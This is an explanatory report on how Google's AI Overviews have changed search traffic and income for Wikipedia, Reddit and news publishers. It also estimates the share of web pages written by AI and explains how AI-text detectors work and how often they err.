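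These estimates come from the October 2026 version. Other papers, including *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026), still cite a loss of about 15% from an earlier version. The newer estimates are about a third as large, but they still amount to roughly 100 million fewer visits from search engines each month. Wikipedia may have lost further page views because readers who never arrive don't follow links to other articles.

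The method works only if English and German traffic would have changed at the same rate without Overviews. The two editions moved closely together before May 2024, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no effect when they pretended that Overviews had arrived in March. But if Americans took up ChatGPT faster than Germans did in the months after Overviews arrived, that could also look like an effect of Overviews. The estimate also depends on the comparison language. A comparison with Japanese, which ends in July 2024 because Japan got Overviews in August, gives a fall of 16.5%. Japanese readers may differ from English readers more than German readers do, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use this comparison only to support the direction of the effect.

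Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes using referrals to measure the effect. Referrals don't include people who type Wikipedia's address or follow a link from another site, so they can't show how much its total readership changed. But they are a suitable measure of visits from search engines, which are the visits publishers are complaining about.

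A loss of about 5% at Wikipedia is closer to the experiment's 16% than it seems. If the whole loss came from American readers, who make up about 40% of the traffic, it would be about 13% of their visits. The true figure for Americans may be lower, because readers in Britain and India also got Overviews in August 2024. Google was also still changing when it showed Overviews that year. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan add that the experiment recruited fairly active users, and that other publishers may lose more than Wikipedia.

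### Comparisons without an experiment

Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, published the most widely reported study of Overviews in July 2025, using browsing records from 900 American adults that March. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of visits to results pages without an Overview and in 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a link inside the Overview in another 1% of those visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

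In Pew's data, people clicked a link on 9% of results pages with an AI Overview and 15% of pages without one, counting clicks inside the Overview. The first rate is 40% lower, almost the same difference as in the experiment. The match is partly luck, because Pew's figure also reflects the difference between questions that a short answer can settle and other searches.

Chapekis and Lieb, who carried out the Pew study, later tried to account for that difference with two colleagues in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). They adjusted for how often each person usually clicks, how long the query was, whether it began with a question word, and whether it had both a noun and a verb. People were still less likely to click when an Overview appeared, though the gap narrowed somewhat for longer queries. Adjusting for wording has limits, because "how old is Madonna"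 and "how safe is skydiving" have the same form and length, but only the first can be answered in two words. Chapekis and colleagues do not claim that Overviews caused the difference.

The records also contained only the addresses people visited, not the results pages they saw, so Pew reran every search in April and collected the pages then. Some searches may have shown an Overview in March but not in April, or the reverse. Pew also counted a click only if the next page a person visited was among the links collected in April, so it would have missed clicks on any links Google had replaced in the meantime. This may be one reason Pew recorded clicks after only 15% of ordinary results pages, while about half of such searches led to a click in the experiment.

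Google told Search Engine Journal that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Pixel Envy notes that Google did not explain the flaws, and objects that Pew did not separate pages with featured snippets and other answer boxes from plain lists of links, although these boxes also affect clicks. The experiment avoids this problem because the extension removed only the Overview and left any other boxes in place.

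Companies that sell search marketing tools and services have reported even larger losses, and PPC Land collects several of their estimates. Ahrefs looked at 300,000 search terms and found that Overviews cut clicks on the top-ranked page by 34.5%, a figure it raised to 58% in February 2026. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found in data from 42 clients that the click-through rate of organic results on searches with an Overview fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025.

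Ahrefs' figures cover only the top-ranked page, so they should be larger than the average loss across all results. The experiment found a loss of about 48% for the first result beneath an Overview, between Ahrefs' two estimates.

However, the companies can't separate the effect of Overviews from that of other changes. Ahrefs' first estimate compares March 2024 with March 2025, and many people started using chatbots during that year. The websites in both datasets belong to organisations that use these companies' tools or services, so they may not be typical of the web.

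Click-through rates can also mislead. Suppose a page appears in 100 searches and gets 20 clicks. Google then starts showing it in another 100 searches, where it gets 5 clicks. Its click-through rate has dropped from 20% to 12.5%, but its total clicks have risen from 20 to 25.

Seer's figures for adverts suggest that something besides Overviews reduced clicks. The click-through rate of adverts on the same searches fell by 68%. If Overviews had caused that fall, hiding them in the experiment should have roughly tripled clicks on adverts, but the number stayed about the same.

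### Why Reddit may have gained

Overviews do not necessarily hurt every website. Zhang, Cui and Zhang studied Reddit, a site of discussion communities on particular topics. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in its ordinary results but does not use them in Overviews, so the researchers used 34,329 adult communities as a comparison for 70,683 others that Overviews can cite. They compared activity before and after 15 August 2024, when Google extended Overviews to Britain, India and four other countries.

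The average number of comments a day rose from about 105 to 115 in communities that Overviews can cite, and fell from 32 to 29 in adult communities, which they cannot cite. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Overviews brought 12.6 extra comments a day, an increase of 12.0%, by adding the rise of 9.2 comments in the first group to the fall of 3.4 in the second. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4%.

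More than a quarter of the estimated gain comes from the decline in adult communities. That share counts as an effect of Overviews only if the other communities would have lost the same number of comments without Overviews. Google could also have changed its ordinary rankings in a way that helped general discussions more than adult ones. The increase in commenting suggests that more people came to Reddit, but the researchers did not measure traffic.

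Zhang and colleagues think that Overviews help where a summary can't replace the original. A summary can tell someone the capital of France, but if they want to know what it is like to live in Paris, it may make them curious about the full discussion. The researchers had a language model sort the communities by whether their value lay mainly in facts or in people's experiences and opinions. The estimated gain was 17.6 comments a day in communities based on experience and 7.7 in those based on facts. Because these are counts rather than percentages, part of the gap could exist because the experience-based communities were busier to begin with.

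The gain then shrank after Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025. In communities based on experience, it fell from about 17 extra comments a day to fewer than 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because people could now ask follow-up questions on Google instead of reading the discussion. The timing roughly fits, since the decline began abruptly around the launch, but AI Mode seems too little used to explain such a large decline. More than a year later, it still made up less than 7% of Google searches.

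Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan offer another reason why Reddit could gain while Wikipedia lost. Reddit is among the sources Overviews cite most often, but for many searches it does not rank near the top of the ordinary results, so a link in an Overview can make it more visible. Wikipedia often ranks near the top already, and the top results lost the most clicks in the experiment.

### The precedent of Google News

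Earlier research on Google News examined whether showing part of an article takes readers away from publishers. The service displays headlines and short excerpts from many newspapers. Some people read only the excerpt, while others discover an article they would not otherwise have found, so the effect on publishers depends on which group is larger.

Google closed its news service in Spain in December 2014. Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jenő Pál found that people's overall news reading then fell by roughly 20%, according to Zhang and colleagues' review. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker studied a period when Google News stopped carrying Associated Press articles, and also concluded that the service brought publishers more visits than it took away. In Germany, where from October 2014 publishers had to give permission for excerpts, Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil found a smaller effect, with losses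 mainly at publishers that refused.

Agarwal and Sen found that hiding Overviews increased visits to websites, probably because an Overview can take the place of the page itself. If Overviews worked like Google News, hiding them would have reduced visits. Being cited doesn't reliably make up for the visits a site loses. Wikipedia lost visits even though it is among the sources that Overviews cite most. The Google News studies fit Reddit better, since part of a discussion may make people want to read the rest.

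### Google's claim that total clicks are stable

Google's statement that total organic clicks are "relatively stable" could still be true if the number of searches had grown enough. With 16% fewer organic clicks per search, searches would have to rise by about 19% to keep the total the same.

Reid compared clicks in 2025 with those a year earlier. Overviews had appeared in the US in May 2024, so comparing August 2025 with August 2024 would miss any initial drop in clicks. It would capture only the effect of later changes, such as showing Overviews in more countries and on more searches.

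In the same post, Reid said that outside reports of dramatic declines often relied on flawed methods, isolated examples, or traffic drops that predated Google's AI features. The criticism is fair for some of the marketing companies' figures, and one website losing half its visitors is weak evidence about the web as a whole. It does not apply to the randomised experiment that Agarwal and Sen published eight months later.

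Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* criticizes Reid for never explaining what "relatively stable" means. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* adds that Google doesn't say how many of the additional searches lead to a click. A monthly count of clicks to outside websites, with AI Mode listed separately, would settle most of the disagreement about the total. It would not show which publishers had lost visits or how much income they lost as a result.

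## What publishers lose in visits and income

The same loss of visits can ruin one publisher and barely affect another. A site's advertising income from search is the product of four numbers:

*impressions × click-through rate × pages per visit × advertising income per page*

A publisher's advertising income from search is the product of four factors, including impressions (the number of times the site's links appear in search results) and the click-through rate. A 40% fall in the click-through rate therefore cuts this income by 40% if the other three factors stay the same. Some visitors also come back later or buy a subscription, and a publisher has to count the value of those readers too.

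Suppose a how-to site funded by advertising and a newspaper that sells subscriptions each get 10 million impressions a month, and both click-through rates fall from 5% to 3%. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Monthly figures (illustration) | How-to site | Subscription newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Visits from search | 500,000, falling to 300,000 | 500,000, falling to 300,000 |
| Adverts shown to search visitors (1.2 pages per visit, 2 cents per page) | $12,000, falling to $7,200 | $12,000, falling to $7,200 |
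| Subscriptions from search visitors | None | $30,000, falling to $18,000 |
| Other income | $3,000 | $258,000 |
| Total | $15,000, falling to $10,200 | $300,000, falling to $283,200 |
| Change in total | −32% | −5.6% |

The how-to site loses almost a third of its income straight away. If it spends $12,000 a month on writers and hosting, its $3,000 monthly profit becomes a loss of $1,800.

The newspaper's subscription figures are based on the assumption that one search visitor in 2,000 subscribes and pays $10 a month for a year. In the first month, the newspaper loses only the $4,800 in advertising, or 1.6% of its income. The rest of the loss builds up over the next year, as earlier subscribers leave and fewer new ones replace them. A newspaper's accounts can therefore look healthy for some time after its visits drop.

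### How far visits from Google have fallen

The best-known figures come from Chartbeat, which sells traffic measurement software to publishers. Google Search referrals to hundreds of its clients fell 40% from July 2025 to July 2026, according to *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). An earlier Chartbeat comparison covered more than 2,500 news sites, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*.

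Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and PCMag, gave investors a similar figure for its own sites in November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*). Two trade bodies had surveyed their members a year earlier. Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic* covers the survey by Digital Content Next, whose members include The New York Times and Condé Nast. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) covers the one by Britain's Association of Online Publishers.

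| Source of the figures | Publishers | Period | Change in visits from Google Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Content Next | 19 member companies | Eight weeks in May and June 2025, against a year earlier | −10% (median) |
| Association of Online Publishers | 8 British groups | First to second quarter of 2025 | −7.1% |
| Chartbeat | Over 2,500 news sites | November 2024 to November 2025 | −33% |
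| Chartbeat | Hundreds of publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% |
| Ziff Davis | Its own sites | Third quarter of 2026, against a year earlier | About −37% |

Most of the 19 companies had lost between 1% and 25%, so the 25% in Digiday's headline is the top of that range, not a typical loss. The British forecast of visits halving by the third quarter of 2027 assumes that a single quarter's fall of 7.1% will repeat nine more times. One quarter is a poor basis for that, because people may read less news in spring than in winter. Even so, 7.1% a quarter is only about 26% a year, and Chartbeat's publishers have since lost visits faster.

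The 40% fall in Chartbeat's figures followed a 20% fall the year before, which together left 48 of every 100 original visits. Ziff Davis lost about 23% and then 37% over two years, which left about 49 of every 100.

Total readership has fallen much less. In Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated*, average weekly page views across the company's clients dropped from 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025, or about 6%. Search supplies only a small part of most publishers' page views. Its share in North America was 12% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Southern's *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (2026). If a publisher gets 18% of its page views from search and loses 40% of those, its total falls by only about 7%.

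That calculation slightly understates what search is worth. When someone arrives from Google and then reads two more articles on the site, Chartbeat counts the first page view as search and the other two as internal traffic. If that person never arrives, the publisher loses all three page views.

Chartbeat describes the change as a redistribution because internal traffic grew from about 38% of page views in 2024 to 41% by the end of 2025. That share rose mostly because total page views fell. At the average weekly totals for those two years, internal traffic barely grew, from 2.90 billion to 2.95 billion page views a week. Visits from emails, apps and private messages did increase, from about 7% of page views to 10%. ChatGPT referrals more than tripled in a year, but chatbots still supplied under 1% of page views.

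### Click-through rates and total visits

DMG Media's *Proposed decision on the CMA’s strategic market status investigation* reports that the Daily Mail's click-through rate was 89% lower on searches that showed an AI Overview. DMG Media, which owns the Mail, submitted the paper to the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator. For searches on British desktop computers in June and July 2025, the rate was 25.23% when the Mail ranked in the top ten and no Overview appeared, and 2.79% when an Overview included a visible link to the Mail.

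The Mail's 89% loss of clicks from Google applies only to searches that showed an Overview, which appeared for about 14% of the 5,000 British search terms DMG Media tracked. If people used all those terms equally often and, without Overviews, would have clicked at the same rate on each, the loss would reduce total clicks by about 12%.

Even on the affected searches, the effect of Overviews was probably smaller than 89%. DMG Media compared different searches with each other, so the gap may also reflect differences in what people were looking for. Authoritas, the search analytics company that supplied DMG Media's figures, put the loss per query for British publishers at almost 50% (Brooker, 2025, *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds*). DMG Media also wants the regulator to make Google pay for content, so it had a reason to submit its worst numbers.

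A better comparison follows one article over time. The PPA, which represents British magazine publishers, gave the regulator the example of an article on how to get rid of a household insect. The article stayed on the first page of results and its impressions held fairly steady, but its click-through rate fell from 5.1% to 0.6% in a year. By the income formula, the article lost nearly nine-tenths of its search income. The PPA presumably chose a striking case, so we can't infer a typical page's loss from it.

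Google's AI answers also produce a new kind of impression. Ziff Davis counted about 2.7 billion of them, nearly ten for every click it received from Google Search. Rijo warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. Ziff Davis's adverts load only when someone opens a page, no matter how often Google cites the publisher.

### Which sites lose most

Reference and how-to pages are easy to replace with a summary. In the Digital Content Next survey, the seven companies outside news had a median loss of 14%, compared with 7% for the twelve news companies. McPhee (2026) reports in *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers* that British health charities have also lost visits because Google shows long AI summaries for health searches. A charity may have no advertising to lose, but people who read a summary of its advice on Google won't see its helpline number or appeal for donations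 unless the summary includes them.

Many of the pages that AI Overviews cite depend on advertising. Xu and colleagues found display adverts on at least 50.6% of the cited pages in their study.

Breaking news has had some protection from Overviews. Google says it doesn't show them for news searches, meaning searches that bring up its row of top stories. DMG Media found exceptions, especially in entertainment news. It also found that an Overview sometimes replaced the top stories once a subject stopped trending, typically after six to nine hours. A newspaper can therefore get its usual visits on the day of an event but lose visits to the explainer that people look for a week later.

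Small sites have lost a much larger share of their search traffic than large ones. In Chartbeat's data, search traffic fell 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% at those with 10,000 to 100,000, and 22% at those with more than 100,000. It isn't clear whether these losses took one year or two. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) says two, but the table in Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) is labeled "YoY Change", meaning one year.

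Part of the gap between small and large sites could also come from how Chartbeat sorted them. Chartbeat doesn't say when it measured size. If it used the latest traffic, a site that fell from 12,000 page views a day to 6,000 would count as small, and its loss would make small sites look worse. The gap is probably too wide for sorting to explain all of it, and small sites have fewer readers who know them by name.

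Readers who go straight to a site are worth more to its publisher than those who arrive from a search, and are less likely to be lost when Google makes changes. DMG Media says people who come for the Mail's home page often stay for half an hour or more, while someone from a search may read one article. But some of these loyal readers reach the home page by typing "Daily Mail" into Google. DMG Media found that AI Mode responded to this search with a summary of the newspaper's history, while the ordinary results page showed that day's stories.

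Large newspapers may be losing search visits too. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites Similarweb estimates that Google search supplies 35.5% of The New York Times's traffic, down from 44% three years earlier. The share could also have fallen because the Times's other visits grew.

### How much of the fall is due to AI

AI Overviews alone can't easily explain a fall of 40% in one year. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, an Overview reduced clicks by 38% on the searches where it appeared. For an effect of that size to explain the whole fall, Google would have had to go from showing no Overviews in July 2025 to showing them on practically every search a year later, but it was already showing many at the start. Publishers may lose more per search than they did in the experiment, which left out phones, and AI Mode and chatbots have also taken some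 visits. But part of the fall probably has other causes.

Changes in Google's rankings are one possible cause of the lost visits, since a page that drops from second place to ninth loses clicks whether or not an AI answer appears above it. Most major British news publishers became less visible in Google's results during 2026, while the newsletter platform Substack became more visible, according to data from the search analytics company Sistrix (Owen, 2026, *Most major U.K. news publishers saw Google search visibility fall in 2026*). Brooker (2026), in *Biggest UK local newsbrands*, reports that most of Britain's largest local news sites lost readers in April 2026, and that those owned by the publisher Reach did worst after changes to Google's algorithm.

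From December 2024 to December 2025, Chartbeat's publishers lost 34% of their page views from Google Search and 16% of those from Google Discover, a feed of articles that Google shows on phones without any search. Comparing the two gives a rough estimate of the loss particular to Search. If the causes of the Discover decline affected Search equally, 84 of every 100 page views from Search would have remained. Only 66 did, so AI answers and anything else particular to Search would account for a further fall of about 21%.

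This check has weaknesses. Google can change what Discover shows at any time, and DMG Media noted in 2025 that Google had begun adding AI summaries to the feed in the United States. According to Axios, Discover and Google Search are also the two biggest sources of what Chartbeat counts as search traffic. Publishers who talk about losing "Google traffic" may mean traffic from either one.

Discover also helps explain why the decline went unnoticed for a while. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* reproduces figures that count Search and Discover together. In July 2025, more than a year after Overviews became part of ordinary search in the United States, the two combined still made up 19% of publishers' referrals, a larger share than in January 2019.

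Publishers have also lost visits from sources other than Google Search. A Press Gazette report quoted in beSpacific's *Global publisher* found that Google Search referrals fell 21% between May 2023 and November 2025, while visits from all outside sources fell 24%. Visits from social media and other sites must therefore have fallen at least as much.

The same figures make the fall of 33% in the year to November 2025 look less dramatic. If referrals were down 33% from November 2024 but only 21% from May 2023, they must have risen about 18% between those two months. November 2024 was the month of the American presidential election, when more people than usual were looking for news. Chartbeat makes a similar point about total page views, noting that more than a billion people were electing leaders in 2024.

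Referrals from Google Search fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026. Weak demand for news is a much less convincing explanation for this latest fall, because July 2026 included the last weeks of the football World Cup and Chartbeat had expected 2026 to be a busy year.

Reading habits may have changed as well. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that fewer people now go directly to publishers or search for them by name, that this decline began some time ago, and that AI is not the root cause. But according to Chartbeat's latest report, covered by Southern (2026) in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, direct visits grew while visits from Search and Discover fell faster than before. The two articles could be describing different publishers.

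SparkToro estimated that visits to the million most popular sites fell 12.2% between 2022 and the third quarter of 2026 while the number of web users rose 24%, a 29.2% drop in visits per person. *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users* (Rijo, 2026) lists apps, AI answers, high traffic during the Covid pandemic and a revised count of users as possible reasons. Because the comparison begins in 2022, part of the drop may predate AI Overviews.

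The evidence that AI answers reduce visits is strongest for pages that kept their ranking and impressions but lost clicks, as the insect article did. The causes are harder to separate for news publishers. AI answers probably account for a substantial part of the fall in their visits from Google Search, but nobody outside Google has the data to say whether it is a third or two-thirds. Google doesn't accept that there is a general problem, and its senior vice president Nick Fox told the BBC that "the web is thriving".

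### Whether income has fallen as far as visits

Three large American publishers reported both traffic and income for the third quarter of 2026. People Inc., which owns Allrecipes and Investopedia, gave its figures on 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*). USA TODAY Co., formerly Gannett, reported in the same week as Ziff Davis.

| Company | Traffic | Advertising | Revenue |
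|---|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis | −37% (visits from Google) | −7.7% (including performance marketing) | −5.6% |
| People Inc. | −26% (all visits to its main sites) | −8% (digital) | +2% (digital) |
| USA TODAY Co. | −14% (monthly visitors) | −32% (adverts that depend on search visitors) | −7.4% |

Income fell less than traffic at all three publishers. For Ziff Davis, the most obvious reason is that only part of its traffic comes from Google, and it also sells subscriptions.

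The explanation must be different for People Inc., because its 26% drop covers visits from every source. Its digital advertising income per visit must have risen by about 24%. It may have charged more for adverts or sold more of them outside its own sites, or the visits it lost may have been the ones that earned the least. Similarly, Mike Reed, chief executive of USA TODAY Co., says search visitors are the users advertisers pay least to reach.

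In *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei (2026) says that visitors from search are worth more than casual visitors from X or Facebook because they arrive wanting something specific. Even so, search visitors could easily be worth less than regular readers.

Other companies, including AI developers, paid People Inc. 49% more to use its articles, an increase of about $17 million. Without that increase, the company's digital revenue would have fallen by roughly 4% instead of growing. The company attributes the lost visits mainly to AI search and says that Overviews now appear on 82% of the searches it tracks.

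USA TODAY Co. shows how a small part of revenue can matter a great deal for profit. Its adverts that depend on search visitors used to bring in about $147 million a year and now bring in about $100 million, less than 5% of its revenue. The loss equals around 2% of revenue. Adjusted operating profit fell by 36%, though print and other businesses contributed to that. The company attributed the advertising loss partly to losing an advertising partner and to Google starting to penalise sites that interfere with the browser's back button.

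Digital revenue at 13 publishers in Britain fell 4.55% in the first quarter of 2026 after a year of growth (Tobitt, 2026, *'First tremors' of AI earthquake showing in digital revenue hit*). Yet 62% of them grew, and a few with heavy losses pulled down the total. Income from display adverts rose 5.06%. Part of the decline came from recruitment adverts, which fell 44.84% and depend on how many people employers want to hire.

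A company can lose search visitors and still increase its revenue quickly. Reddit's advertising revenue rose 54% to $847 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). In October, its visits from search were falling by more than a million a week. Its daily user count has stopped growing, so the lost visits may reduce its income later.

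### Job cuts and closures

People Inc. is cutting 195 jobs, Ziff Davis plans to reduce its staff by 10% by the end of 2026, and USA TODAY Co. has cut its annual costs by $100 million. Lost search traffic is one of several reasons for these cuts. People Inc.'s print revenue fell by $25 million, or 16%, in the same quarter. At Ziff Davis, AI now writes more than 90% of the code changes its programmers submit, so the company may need fewer programmers regardless of its traffic.

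Ziff Davis has also written down the value of businesses it had bought, by $54.8 million for health media in the second quarter of 2026 and $29.6 million for technology and shopping in the third. A write-down means the company expects to earn less from a business than it did before, but it doesn't involve paying out cash. PPC Land notes that Ziff Davis gave no specific cause for the health media write-down.

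Smaller publishers have described far worse losses. Xu and colleagues cite The Planet D, a travel blog that lost 90% of its traffic after AI Overviews arrived and then shut down, and Stereogum, a music site that blamed Overviews for a 70% drop in its advertising revenue. These losses are much larger than the average effect in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, so lower rankings or other changes may have contributed. Two cases are also too few to estimate how many sites have closed.

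Most of the income figures come from large companies, because they have to publish accounts and the owner of a hobby site with 5,000 page views a day does not. Large sites have also lost the smallest share of their search traffic. If the how-to site in the example lost 60% of its search visits, as Chartbeat's small publishers did, its income would fall by 48%.

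## How much of the web is AI-written

AI has made web pages much cheaper to write. Estimates from 2026 of how much of the web is AI-written range from 10% to about 50%. They differ largely because some researchers looked at every page in a web archive and others only at new articles. All of them relied on AI detectors, since few websites disclose their use of AI.

### How detectors work

Binoculars, a free detector, uses two related language models to measure how predictable a text is. Language models mostly pick likely words, so very predictable text is more likely to have come from one.

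Text on some subjects is harder to predict than text on others, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The detector Binoculars allows for this by dividing a text's perplexity, which measures how unexpected its words are to one model, by its cross-perplexity, which measures how unexpected one model's predictions are to another model. A low ratio suggests that AI wrote the text. The method can fail on famous human writing. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reports that its tool, which uses Binoculars, classed a website hosting the Bible as AI-written, because language models have seen the Bible so often in training that they can predict it.

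Other detectors learn from examples. The company Pangram trains its detectors on texts labelled as human, AI-edited or AI-generated, and the detectors learn patterns of wording that separate the groups. Pangram sells its most accurate detector and gives away a smaller one, Open Pangram.

A detector can flag a human text as AI (a false positive) or miss an AI text (a false negative). Adjusting it to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other. On one standard test, cutting the false positive rate of a detector called Binoculars from 5% to 1% raised the share of AI texts it missed from 20% to 27%. Short texts are also harder to classify. Binoculars missed 4% of AI texts that were 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, but 20% of those that were 128 tokens long.

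Even a small false-positive rate matters when most sites are human-written. He and Govindan give an example in which 5% of sites are AI-written and the detector wrongly flags 1% of human sites. Out of 1,000 sites, 50 are AI-written and 950 are human. If the detector catches all 50 and wrongly flags 9.5 of the others, then 9.5 of its 59.5 flags are wrong, or about one in six. If AI had written 25% of the sites, only about one flag in 34 would be wrong, because there would be fewer human sites to flag and more AI sites to catch.

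A detector can therefore be useful for estimating how much of the web is AI-written but unsafe for judging whether one writer used AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Caine Prize for African Writing, which put its winning story under review in October 2026 after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. The story's author denies using AI.

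### Why free detectors miss newer models

Free detectors fail to identify text from the newest models, as He and Govindan acknowledge. Binoculars usually measures predictability with Falcon-7B, a small model from 2023, which may rate a much newer model's word choices as unlikely. Open Pangram's training data included text from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, but none from their successors. Companies that sell detectors can keep retraining them, but using one would have cost He and Govindan over 300 times as much.

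Visokay and colleagues' data suggest that Binoculars now misses most AI text on the web. It caught between 34% and 73% of the AI texts in the researchers' test collections, but only 8% to 13% of the web pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest data. Open Pangram probably flagged some human-written pages by mistake, but hardly enough to explain such a low rate.

Commercial detectors do much better in published tests. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026), the marketing agency Graphite tested three of them on 6,000 articles it had generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On average, the detectors missed between 0.07% and 1.97% of the articles. However, Graphite did not test AI-generated text that a person had edited.

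### Existing pages and new ones

The share of new pages written by AI can be several times the share of all pages written by AI, because so many pages are older than ChatGPT. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 pages, all written by people, and then adds 100 pages a year, half of them written by AI. After three years, 150 of its 1,300 pages are AI-written, or about 12%, compared with 50% of the pages added each year.

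The result also depends on whether researchers count sites or articles. If nine people each write a blog with 10 posts and a tenth blog has 90 AI-written posts, AI has written one blog in ten but half of all the posts. AI makes it easy to publish in bulk, so counting articles will tend to give a higher AI share than counting sites.

A search engine can return old pages as well as new ones, so the AI-written share of all pages better shows what it can choose from now, while that share among new pages better predicts what it will be able to choose from in a few years.

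### An estimate that corrects for detector errors

In October 2026, Visokay and colleagues published the most thorough estimate. They took 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots made between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that collects a new snapshot of the public web roughly once a month. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, which excludes most short posts. The estimate also leaves out pages behind a login or on sites that block Common Crawl's crawler.

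Because a simple random sample would have contained very few pages from the best-known domains, the researchers sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank. A domain's PageRank is high when many other domains link to it, especially if those domains are themselves widely linked to. The researchers sampled domains from each tier, then pages from each domain, and weighted the results to match the whole archive.

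The raw share of flagged pages is a mixture of correct flags and mistakes:

*flagged share = AI share × detection rate + human share × false-positive rate*

Suppose a detector catches 72% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones. Those are roughly Open Pangram's rates on one collection of English AI texts and on English web pages from before 2022. If 25% of pages are AI-written, the detector correctly flags 18% of all pages and wrongly flags another 3.4%, for a total of 21.4%. Someone who knows both error rates can work backwards from 21.4% to the true 25%:

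*AI share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)*

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. They ran Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on pages with English text, and let the false-positive rates vary with language, length, type of domain and PageRank tier. They measured false positives on the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text. Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 sampled pages from this period, while Open Pangram flagged 1,593, so nearly all of Open Pangram's flags must have been mistakes. To measure how much AI text the detectors miss, they used texts known to involve AI.

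An estimated 23.6% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| On the most linked-to domains | 11.6% |
| On the least linked-to domains | 27.5% |
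| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The top tier has about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the Financial Times. The bottom tier contains 90% of all domains, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two lowest tiers account for 78.8% of the growth since December 2021, not much more than their 70.5% share of the pages.

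The gap between tiers stays about the same when the researchers adjust for language, length and type of domain. Someone who browsed by following links would therefore see AI text less often than the 23.6% average suggests. The link tiers do not show how often people find AI-written pages through search engines, which also rank pages by how well they match the query.

The uncertainty is wider than the range of 22.9% to 24.4%. The detector Binoculars was nearly useless on these pages, so the estimate rests mostly on another detector, Open Pangram. The researchers also had to assume that the detectors' error rates changed only once after 2021. Under that assumption, other reasonable versions of the calculation gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. Assuming that error rates never changed raises the estimate to 27.7% but fits the data much worse.

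The assumption matters because nobody has a large set of recent web pages known to be written by humans. If Open Pangram flags more pages in 2026 than in 2024, AI may have written more of them, or the detector may be mistaking more human pages for AI. In a small trial, Visokay and colleagues let the false-positive rate keep changing, and the estimate for the latest pages fell to between 9% and 22%. The data were not enough to tell which version was right. About a quarter is still the best single estimate, but a true figure of 20% would not be very surprising.

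### Three other counts

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, got a much lower figure from the same archive. For Pew Research Center, they ran 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots through Open Pangram. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, the figure was 35%.

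The 35% figure comes from a fairly small and unusual group of pages. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, so at most about 1,500 of the 10,000 pages could have counted towards it. The 10% and 35% figures could both be right if about a quarter of all pages dated from after ChatGPT's launch.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, aimed to sample 10,000 pages a month that were new to the Internet Archive from August 2022 to May 2025, with no more than one from each site. They ran Pangram's commercial detector on the longest paragraph of each page, and by mid-2025 it classified about 35% of the pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted. They describe this as the share of new websites, but some pages may have been online for years before the archive first saved them, in which case the true share for new pages was higher.

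Graphite counted only articles, using 55,400 in English from Common Crawl dated between January 2020 and March 2026. It averaged the results of detectors from Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero. It counted an article as AI-written if AI had generated or helped with most of the text or, for GPTZero, if the detector labelled it as AI or mixed. The AI-written share of new articles reached 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's launch and 48% after two years. It was 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later.

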